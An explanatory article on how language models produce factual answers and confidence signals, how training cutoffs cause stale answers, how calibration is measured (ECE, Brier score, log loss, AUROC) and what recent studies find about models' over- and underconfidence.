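# Confidence, correctness and training cutoffs in language models' factual answers

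## How a language model answers a factual question

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and many people now ask them factual questions they would once have typed into a search engine. Right and wrong answers are written in much the same fluent prose, so readers need another way to spot errors. One possible signal is the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that its answer is correct. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels. Answers can also be out of date, because the text a model learns from ends at some date, called its training cutoff, and the world keeps changing afterwards.

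Suppose someone asks a model "Who is the chief executive of Apple?" with web search switched off.

### From question to answer

Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are short pieces of text: a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark. The model reads the sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

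p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This is the token probability, the probability the model assigns to a given next piece of text. At the start of the answer it might be 0.90 for "Tim", 0.04 for "The" and 0.02 for "John", with the remainder spread thinly over everything else. (These numbers are invented.)

A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "John" would come up about one time in fifty and could begin a wrong answer. The chosen token is added to the text, the model runs again on the longer text, and "Cook" comes next, perhaps with probability 0.99. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer.

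Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps gives 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89, for "Tim Cook". This is the probability that the model continues that text with those two tokens, not the probability that Tim Cook runs Apple. The model also assigns some probability to other wordings of the same claim, such as "The chief executive is Tim Cook", so the figure for any one wording can understate the model's total support for the claim.

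### Where the answer comes from

The scores depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Pretraining sets most of them. The developer assembles a very large body of text, and at each position the model predicts the next token from the ones before it. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over the whole corpus. The result is a base model, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as an approximation of the distribution of text in its training corpus.

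A base model learns facts from its training text rather than from people entering them one by one. If thousands of sentences in that text connect Apple's chief executive with Tim Cook, training adjusts the weights so that the model gives his name a high probability where the chief executive's name would appear. Stored knowledge is whatever a model can recall from its weights alone, without search or documents. It consists of tendencies to continue certain texts in certain ways. Unlike a database, it has no entry for Apple with a source and the date when somebody last checked it, and this difference matters for every question about the model's confidence.

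A base model given the question "Who is the chief executive of Apple?" may well continue with another question instead of answering, because quizzes and lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. Post-training turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model of that name, describes three stages of post-training. Supervised finetuning trains the model on example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training adjusts the weights to make answers like those more likely. Anthropic (2026) describes the same broad order for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, with pretraining on large and diverse datasets to acquire language abilities, followed by "substantial post-training" to make it an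 effective assistant.

A model learns most of what it can recall about companies, people and places during pretraining. Post-training has more influence on how the model uses that knowledge, including how long its answer is, how confident the answer sounds, and whether it answers at all. In a base model, a token's probability estimates how likely that token is to come next in text of this kind. After post-training, the probability also reflects which continuations the developer rewarded.

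### Three places to look for confidence

Token probabilities are the most direct place to look for a model's confidence, but the probability of an answer can be split among different wordings. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models questions such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, each with four numbered options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a less similar one and one from an unrelated category. The model had to reply with a single digit, so each answer had only one wording. Its confidence was the probability of the digit it chose, after a correction that brought the raw figures closer to actual accuracy. This method is harder to use with many commercial services because they do not show token probabilities to their users.

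Stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence, requires no access to the model's internals. Someone asks the model how sure it is, and the model writes a number or a phrase. In the same experiment, each model saw the question, the options and its own earlier answer in a separate pass, then chose one of ten confidence classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. Other designs ask for a number from 0 to 100, or for the answer and the confidence together in one reply. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that the method uses the same text interface as the answer, so it can be used with closed models.

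A model generates a stated confidence of "90%" one token at a time, just as it generated "Tim Cook". Nothing in the mechanism forces that figure to match the probability the model gave to the name.

The remaining place is abstention, where the model declines to answer, for instance by writing "I don't know". Kumaran and colleagues offered this as a fifth option in a later phase of their experiment, and they describe the model as abstaining when its internal confidence falls below a threshold. On that account, whether a model answers shows only which side of the threshold its confidence was on. The threshold depends on the instructions and the training, so two models with identical confidence in every answer could abstain at very different rates. Abstention is still the signal that an ordinary user is most likely to see, and developers record it. Anthropic, for example, marks each answer as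 right, wrong or declined when it tests its models on factual questions without lookup.

A model's confidence in an answer can be judged from the probability it assigns to the answer's tokens, the confidence it states when asked, and whether it answers or declines. One would expect all three to indicate high confidence when the question is who was Apple's chief executive in 2025. They may disagree when the question is who runs a small regional firm. The model might assign the most probable name a probability of only 0.35, with several other names close behind, but say it is 80% sure when asked. It might also give the name without hedging when it could have declined to answer.

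The three readings can disagree partly because they come from different computations. Token probabilities measure how likely each possible continuation is at the moment of answering. The model usually generates the stated number later, from text that already contains the chosen answer and may contain no trace of the alternatives. The likelihood of an "I don't know" reply depends heavily on how often post-training rewarded it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that token-based and stated confidence are not interchangeable, and that a stated number may reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer more than an estimate of whether the answer is true.

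Stated confidence and abstention can come apart too, and a little arithmetic makes the conflict visible. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, consider a game in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. With confidence c, the expected score from answering is

c − (1 − c)λ

which is positive only when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). If a wrong answer costs nine points, answering pays only above 0.9. A model that states a confidence of 0.6 under those rules and answers anyway has an expected score of −3 by its own number. Either the 0.6 was not a good report of whatever drives the model's behaviour, or the choice to answer took no account of it. A reader who sees only the final answer has no way of telling which.

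### Calibration is not accuracy

The usual illustration of calibration is a weather forecaster who gives a chance of rain each day, which Kalai and colleagues take from a 1982 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. Dawid requires that it rain on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 80%, on about 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and likewise for every other number the forecaster uses. This is stricter than requiring the average forecast to match the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster who said 80% on half of the days and 20% on the others would meet that weaker requirement if it rained on half of the days in each group, even though every forecast was misleading.

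A language model is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, just as a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. Because calibration is a property of a collection of answers, a single wrong answer given with 80% confidence does not show that the model is poorly calibrated. About one in five such answers should be wrong.

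Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and it can vary independently of calibration. A model that gets 50 out of 100 questions right and attaches a confidence of 0.5 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but not much use as a reference work. A model that gets 90 right and attaches 0.99 to every answer is far more accurate but overconfident, because a confidence of 0.99 implies one error in a hundred and it makes ten. Most people would sensibly prefer the second model for looking things up, as long as they ignored the 0.99. Neither model helps anyone decide which answers to check, because each assigns the same confidence to its right and wrong answers. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is a separate property called discrimination, which has its own measures.

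Measuring correctness and calibration requires an answer key, and for questions about the present, the correct answers can change. A set of answers with well-calibrated confidence in January may be overconfident by September, even though the model has not changed.

### The training cutoff and three kinds of wrong answer

Training data have to stop somewhere. A developer needs to collect the text, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material before the model can learn from it, and after pretraining come post-training, testing and release. When training ends, the weights stay as they are. A conversation can put new text in front of a model, but it does not rewrite the weights. A released model is therefore already somewhat behind the news on its first day. (A single cutoff date also simplifies things: Anthropic's *Models overview* separates the date up to which a model's knowledge is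 most reliable from the date at which its training data end.)

The gap then grows for as long as the model remains in service. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Opus 4.5 has training data up to August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.7 up to January 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 22 January 2027 as the retirement date for Opus 4.5, almost seventeen months after its training data ends, and 16 April 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Opus 4.7. Models stay in service this long because businesses build software around a particular model and need time to test a replacement, which may behave differently on their tasks.

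Apple changed its chief executive during that window. In April 2026 Apple (2026) announced that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would succeed Tim Cook on 1 September. ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026) reports that the handover took place on that date. If a model with data up to January 2026 and no search answered "Tim Cook", it was correct until 31 August and wrong from 1 September. If it gave the name a token probability of 0.89 on 31 August, it gave the same probability when asked the same question the next day.

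"Tim Cook" in September 2026 is a stale answer, one that was correct at some time up to the cutoff but has since become wrong. The training text overwhelmingly supported it, and the model makes the mistake by retrieving the fact it learned.

A different sort of error occurs when a fact predates the cutoff but the training text left it out, or mentioned it too rarely for the model to retain it. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. These answers are hallucinations in the usual sense, meaning plausible but false statements. A birthday does not change, so the age of the training data did not cause the errors. Better coverage of the same period could have supplied the date.

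Questions about events after the cutoff pose a different problem. If the January 2026 model is asked what day Apple announced Cook's successor, more training text from before its cutoff would not supply the date, and there is no earlier answer for it to repeat. The appropriate reply is that it does not know, or that the event may fall outside its training data. It may instead invent a date, or give the outdated answer that Apple has not announced a successor.

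If Apple changes its chief executive after a model's training cutoff, the model can make different kinds of error depending on how someone phrases the question. Asked "Who is the chief executive?", it may give the former chief executive's name. Answering "When did the new one take over?" requires a date that wasn't in its training data, though only this question's wording hints that something has changed.

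## How calibration is measured

To check a model's calibration, a researcher needs a set of questions with known answers, the model's answer to each question, and a confidence for each answer. The model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every value c that it uses. The left-hand side is the probability that an answer is correct, given that its confidence is c. A finite test can't check this value by value. If only one answer has a confidence of 0.83, the share correct at 0.83 is either 0 or 1, and neither result is evidence of much. The practical measures therefore pool answers in some way, and they differ in what the pooling hides.

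Three hypothetical models each answer the same 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, and Model B gives every answer 0.70. Model C gives 0.95 to 60 answers, of which 57 are correct, and 0.325 to the other 40, of which 13 are correct.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To draw a reliability diagram, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots one point per bin, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Model A's only point, (0.90, 0.70), is well below the diagonal. Model B's only point, (0.70, 0.70), and Model C's two points are on it. Careful researchers also show how many answers each point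 represents, because a point based on five answers can be far from the model's true accuracy by chance.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, n is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is their average confidence. Model A's ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. Models B and C both have an ECE of 0, the best possible value.

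Model B's confidence is nevertheless useless for finding errors, because it is 0.70, the model's overall accuracy, for every answer. Model C put 27 of its 30 wrong answers in the low-confidence group, but this does not improve its ECE. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of reasoning models, warns that confidence can have a good ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones, so it reports two other measures alongside ECE.

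ECE also averages over the test's mix of questions. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.8 for all its answers on history and sport, and is right 95% of the time on history and 65% on sport. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0, but the model is overconfident for someone who asks only about sport.

### Scoring each answer

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

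Brier = (1/n) Σ_i (q_i − a_i)²

where q_i is the confidence in answer i, and a_i is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Model A incurs 0.01 on each of its 70 correct answers and 0.81 on each of its 30 wrong ones, for an average of 0.25. Model B scores 0.21 and Model C about 0.116, so the Brier score separates the two models that ECE could not.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call a scoring rule proper if its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being correct. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the stated confidence is q, the expected score is

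p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) does not depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero only when q = p. The expected score is therefore worse if q is higher or lower than p.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into components that explain the example well:

Brier = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin. Resolution is the average squared gap between each bin's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when accuracy differs a lot between bins. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. Model A's score is 0.21 plus 0.04 for reliability error, Model B's is 0.21, and Model C's is 0.21 minus about 0.094 for resolution.

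The uncertainty term makes Brier scores hard to compare between models with different accuracy. A model that is right 99 times in 100 and always assigns 0.99 confidence gets a Brier score of about 0.01, far better than Model C's, even though it assigns its one error the same confidence as its correct answers.

Log loss is another proper scoring rule. It charges −log q for a correct answer and −log(1 − q) for a wrong one, and averages over all answers:

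Log loss = −(1/n) Σ_i [a_i log q_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − q_i)]

Log loss, the same kind of penalty that pretraining applies to tokens, is about 4.6 for a wrong answer given with confidence 0.99, about 6.9 at 0.999, and infinite at 1.00. The Brier score never exceeds 1 for an answer. Log loss is therefore more sensitive to confident errors, which readers would most want to know about, but a single wrong answer given with confidence 1.00 can outweigh thousands of other answers. Evaluators have to replace 1.00 with something like 0.999, and that arbitrary choice affects the result.

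### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

AUROC measures discrimination. Pair every correct answer with every wrong one, count the pairs in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, and count ties as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the correct answer higher + ½ × ties) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

A value of 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one, and random numbers would average 0.5. Models A and B tie on every pair and get 0.5. Model C has 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. In 57 × 27 = 1,539 of them, the correct answer is in the high group and the wrong one is in the low group. Another 522 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,539 + 261) / 2,100, or about 0.86.

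| Model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| B: always 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| C: 0.95 or 0.325 | 0 | 0.116 | 0.37 | 0.86 |

AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged. Damani and colleagues tested a model on questions that draw on several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Using the average probability of the tokens in each answer as the confidence gave an AUROC of 0.72, the highest of any method they compared, but an ECE of 0.36. The model was right 63% of the time, so a constant confidence of 1 would have had an ECE of 0.37. Nearly all the averages must therefore have been close to 1, but the small differences among them still helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

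A confidence estimator can also achieve a high AUROC by tracking which questions are hard, without any information about which answers are wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question. It reaches an AUROC of 0.83, a Brier score of 0.17 and a perfect ECE. But it would give two conflicting answers to the same question identical confidence scores, so it couldn't help someone choose between them.

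The contrast between Models B and C also appears in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested five small models from the Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and maths problems. They compared recalibrated stated confidence with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. On 842 questions, stated confidence had the better ECE (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) and twice the resolution. Anyone comparing the two by ECE alone would have chosen the worse signal. The models were right on only 28% of these questions, and the recalibrated confidence mostly stayed near that rate.

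### Error against the share of questions answered

In practice, people often use a model's confidence to decide whether to show an answer or withhold it. To evaluate this, researchers rank the answers by confidence, keep only the most confident ones, and plot the error rate among them against the share kept. This plot is called a risk-coverage curve.

For Model C, the error rate is 5% when it answers up to 60 of the 100 questions. Beyond that, it includes answers from the weaker group, and the error rate rises to about 21% at 80 questions and 30% at 100. The curves for Models A and B are flat at 30% because each model's answers are all tied in confidence, so there is no better way to choose among them than at random.

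The shape of the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a badly calibrated model can still have an excellent curve. Calibration matters when someone has to choose the cut-off in advance. If confidence is calibrated, a user who keeps only answers with confidence of 0.9 or above can expect at most about 10% of them to be wrong, provided the new questions resemble the test questions. With an overconfident model, the user has to find a suitable cut-off by testing on questions with known answers.

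If a model decides for itself when to decline a question, the test produces one point instead of a curve. Error rates alone then favor the model that declines most. A model that answers only the five easiest questions in a hundred could have an error rate of zero.

### What distorts a measurement

All of these measures are calculated from recorded answers, and choices made before the calculation can change the result by as much as the differences researchers hope to detect.

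ECE depends partly on how the answers are binned. In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, a third method predicted reliability from the network's internal activations. With ten bins, its ECE was 0.034, almost the same as the 0.033 for stated confidence. With fifteen bins, the same answers and confidences gave 0.050 and 0.037. Bins of equal width can also leave some with hundreds of answers and others with two. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes a variant that sets the boundaries so that each bin holds the same number of answers. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids bins by using SmoothECE, which smooths the data instead. Figures from different papers may also not measure the same thing, because some papers report a root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps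 more weight. If half the answers have a gap of 0.2 and the others have none, ECE is 0.10 and the root-mean-square version is 0.14.

Small samples push ECE upwards, because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fall evenly into ten bins, luck alone gives it an expected ECE of about 0.10. With 10,000 answers it would be about 0.01. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate overstates the binned error, possibly by different amounts for different models, so comparing models can mislead even when they answer the same questions. A statistical test based on the usual estimate also rejects well-calibrated models too often, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025).

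Corrected estimators subtract an approximation of this bias. In experiments in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) on simulated data modelled on image classifiers, the correction worked better with equal-count bins than with equal-width ones. Reporting an interval is the simpler safeguard. Ghosh and colleagues predicted that their three confidence signals would differ in ECE. Over the whole test, the best and worst differed by 0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.027, so they counted the prediction as falsified.

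Errors in the answer key lower measured accuracy most for the most accurate models. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.98, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Only about 93% of its answers will match the key, so the model will look overconfident by five percentage points. The same key would lower the measured accuracy of a model that is right half the time by only about 2.5 points. A key can also be out of date. For example, if a key from August 2026 is used in October, "John Ternus" will be marked wrong as the name of Apple's chief executive. A key can also list only one answer to a question that has several.

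Even with an accurate answer key, a grader has to decide whether "Timothy D. Cook" matches "Tim Cook". In large tests, the grader is software or another language model. Ghosh and colleagues checked 200 automatic grades by hand and agreed with 195. All five mistakes came from the program that graded mathematical expressions, which had rejected correct answers because of their formatting. That program was right only about 90% of the time on the sample. Its mistakes lowered measured accuracy and made the models look more overconfident on maths than they were.

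How a model is asked for its confidence may matter more than any of this. Ghosh and colleagues used three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the answers in a similar order. The researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60, but found 0.13 between numbers and labels, 0.25 between labels and passing, and −0.07 between numbers and passing. About 87% of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models passed in 27% of those cases, although under these rules passing makes sense only when confidence is below two thirds. The largest of these models has 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and bigger ones may well be more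 consistent. Still, the result makes it hard to describe a model's stated confidence without giving the prompt.

Training a model to use a particular format does not remove the problem. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to express confidence in different ways. On maths, the version limited to "low", "medium" and "high" had an ECE of 0.18, against 0.14 for a version that gave probabilities. On other question sets, most of them factual, the version with labels had the lower ECE, at 0.24 against 0.33. The version that gave probabilities had the better AUROC in both cases.

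### Long answers

The measures so far assume that an answer is either right or wrong. But a biography may contain twenty true statements and five false ones, so an evaluator first has to decide what the confidence applies to.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) asked five models for biographies and for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A language model split each response into claims, around 25 per response, and compared each claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. In biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims but only 46% of the sentences were correct, because a sentence often contains several claims and one false claim can make the whole sentence incorrect. A constant confidence of 0.72 would therefore be perfectly calibrated for that model's claims but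 badly overconfident for its sentences.

Bouchard and colleagues estimated confidence in each claim by generating ten more responses to the same prompt and measuring how far they supported the claim. The best method for each model and question set had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, which is useful but far from reliable, and ECE was rarely below 0.1. For the Gemini biographies, discarding the least confident half of the claims still raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. The labels are somewhat suspect because Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, also graded the claims, and a true claim that the Wikipedia article omits could count as an error.

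A model like Model B can also score well when claims are scored individually. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on the accuracy of long answers, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because ECE and the Brier score can favour a model that gives every claim the same confidence, equal to the average accuracy.

The largest test of confidence in long responses takes a different route and grades only the conclusion. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, gave twelve open-weight models questions from five multiple-choice sets and three arithmetic sets, mostly in science and maths. They took 250 questions from each set and sampled ten responses per prompt, for a total of 685,000. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to about 2,400 on graduate-level science. They then applied four methods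 to the same stored responses, so that differences between methods could not come from differences in the text:

- stated confidence
- P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true or false and reads off the probability of the "true" option
- claim-conditioned probability, which scores each token against alternatives that would change the meaning and multiplies the scores
- answer consistency, the share of the other nine responses that reach the same conclusion

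Only answer consistency was well calibrated. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and had no visible relation to accuracy in ordinary instruction-tuned models, though OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. P(True) was close to 1 for many models whether or not the answer was right. Claim-conditioned probability tended towards 0 instead, because it is a product of many numbers below 1. At 0.99 per token, a 1,000-token response has a probability of about 0.00004.

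This seems to contradict Ghosh and colleagues, who found a lower ECE for stated confidence than for agreement between samples. The results probably differ because Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated the stated numbers first, which pulled them towards the average accuracy and so lowered the ECE, whereas Müller and colleagues used the numbers as the models gave them. Both studies found agreement more informative than stated confidence.

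The grading in the larger study seems reliable. Three different models re-graded 10,000 responses and all agreed on 97.7% of them, although models can share a mistake. Only the conclusion counts, so a response that reaches the right number through a false statement about chemistry is scored as correct. It is less clear how far the main finding extends to everyday factual questions. On the multiple-choice sets, the models judged each of the four options separately, and agreement on a yes-or-no verdict is probably easier to reach than agreement on a name or a date. The researchers note that an open-ended answer is harder to match with other answers of the same meaning, and that a model that repeats a mistake in every sample will get high confidence for it.

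## How well calibrated current models are

Some commercial models now state confidences within about seven percentage points of their accuracy, but another recent model is off by more than thirty. Both figures come from ConfidenceBench, a test that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Confidence Bench*.

### Stated confidence on private questions

The first author wrote 200 questions with four options each and kept them private so that no model could train on them. Fifty are physical puzzles. (Someone puts a marble in a mug with a hole in the bottom, then turns the mug upside down on a table. Where is the marble?) Fifty are precise calculations, and fifty ask for particular words in well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter novel. The last fifty are "unknowable" to anyone who wasn't there, like the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on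 1 April 2026. The model gives a letter for its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for its confidence, and is told that 25 means a random guess. Fifteen models each answered the whole set three times, with GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort counted as three models.

The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

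| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
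| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score, but more of Gemini's score comes from answering more questions correctly. Opus's confidence figures improved its score by 0.079 over using the same confidence for every answer, about twice the improvement for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence figures gave no improvement. Flash-Lite would have scored much better with a confidence of 55% on every answer. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or above 80%, with little relation to whether the answer was right.

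ffrench-Constant and colleagues use a different baseline, 0.1875, which is the expected score of someone who guesses at random and says 25%. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. It's an odd bar, though. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% scores 0.24, which is "worse than random" by this standard, although its answers are far more useful and its confidence is just as honest.

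The larger model had the better Brier score in every pair from the same family and generation, and successive Claude Sonnet releases improved from 0.251 to 0.183 to 0.145. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. The standard deviation across runs was 0.006 to 0.016, so the standard and high scores are indistinguishable.

On the unknowable questions, the stronger models' stated confidence was 25%, but they were right much more often, which the researchers describe as underconfidence. This looks like a flaw in the questions. If the options contained no clues, accuracy on fifty questions should stay near 25%, give or take about six points. Perhaps some of the wrong options were easy to rule out. The human comparison is also weak, since it rests on one person with web access and a minute per question. Only the book and unknowable questions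 cover the sort of facts people look up. The newest models tested, Opus 4.6 and the Gemini 3.1 family, already have successors.

### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

A larger study of older models shows how much question difficulty matters. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six question sets. They published their analysis plan beforehand and list where they departed from it. On most sets, the models reasoned briefly, chose an answer and gave a probability that it was correct. Overall, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%.

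That nine-point gap hides large differences between the sets. These averages over the eleven models come from the study's figures for each model:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 |
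| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| HaluEval-QA (judging given answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect and have documented it in people since the 1970s. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reported it in AI before Michael and colleagues, who describe their evidence as novel. The three models in the 2025 paper were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones, and their confidence responded less to difficulty than people's does.

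"Hard" means hard for the model in question. On the same logic puzzles, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%, whereas OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was right 97% of the time with a confidence of 82%. Someone who saw only the confidence figures would have picked the wrong model. (The puzzle results rest on just 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept only those that every model had answered in a usable format.)

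The trivia results are closest to ordinary factual questions. The models were slightly underconfident on SciQ and overconfident by ten points on BoolQ. Some of the apparent overconfidence on BoolQ could come from flaws in the test. Eight of the eleven models scored between 83% and 86% on BoolQ, even though their scores on the puzzles differed enormously, and accuracy can level off like this when questions are ambiguous or the answer key has errors. The key dates from 2019, so a few of its answers may also be out of date.

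In HaluEval-QA, researchers showed each model a short passage, a question and an answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's average estimate was 96%, and o3's was 54%. Sonnet 4's estimate was far too high, but this might reflect a tendency to endorse answers presented as its own as much as a failure to spot errors.

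The wording of the question changes the size of the gap here too. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked twelve models to rate effort and ability as well as confidence, and compared the success rate each rating implied with the actual one. On standard tasks, eleven models' confidence ratings were 10 to 41 points too high, while the Claude model's were about 3 points too low. For the GPT model, the gap was 11 points when the question was about confidence and less than half a point when it was about ability. The hard-easy effect also appeared in the effort ratings. Relative to accuracy, all twelve models' effort-based estimates were higher on hard tasks than on standard ones.

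### How much of the effect is statistical

A perfectly calibrated model can show a hard-easy effect. The model that gave 0.8 to every question on history and sport was calibrated overall, but it was underconfident on history, its easier subject, and overconfident on sport. Sorting questions by how often other models get them right would produce a similar split if the model couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones. Such a model discriminates poorly, but its confidence is not too high or too low overall.

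The same thing happens more generally. Let p be the model's true chance of being right on a type of question, and c its confidence. Calibration requires that the average of p among questions with confidence c is equal to c. It follows that Cov(c, p) = Var(c), so if confidence is plotted against p, the best-fitting line has the slope

Cov(c, p) / Var(p) = Var(c) / Var(p)

Unless the model estimates the difficulty of every question perfectly, c varies less than p and the slope is below 1. Confidence then rises more slowly than accuracy as questions get easier, which is the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues favour a similar explanation, in which confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy that regresses towards its mean.

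Imperfect information can't be the full explanation. It can shift a calibrated model's confidence between easy and hard questions, but the model's average confidence still equals its accuracy, and the models in the study were nine points too confident overall. The study's LifeEval test also gives models enough information to tell which questions are hard. It provides an American's sex and minimum age, then asks the model to predict the age at death and estimate how likely the prediction is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A prediction is clearly much less likely to be within one year than within 20, and official life tables supply the correct probability for each range.

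The models lowered their confidence for the narrower range, but not by enough. They gave an average of 34% for a one-year range, when the true probability was 10%, and 81% for a twenty-year range, when it was 92%. A straight line through those two points crosses from overconfidence to underconfidence at a true probability of about 66%.

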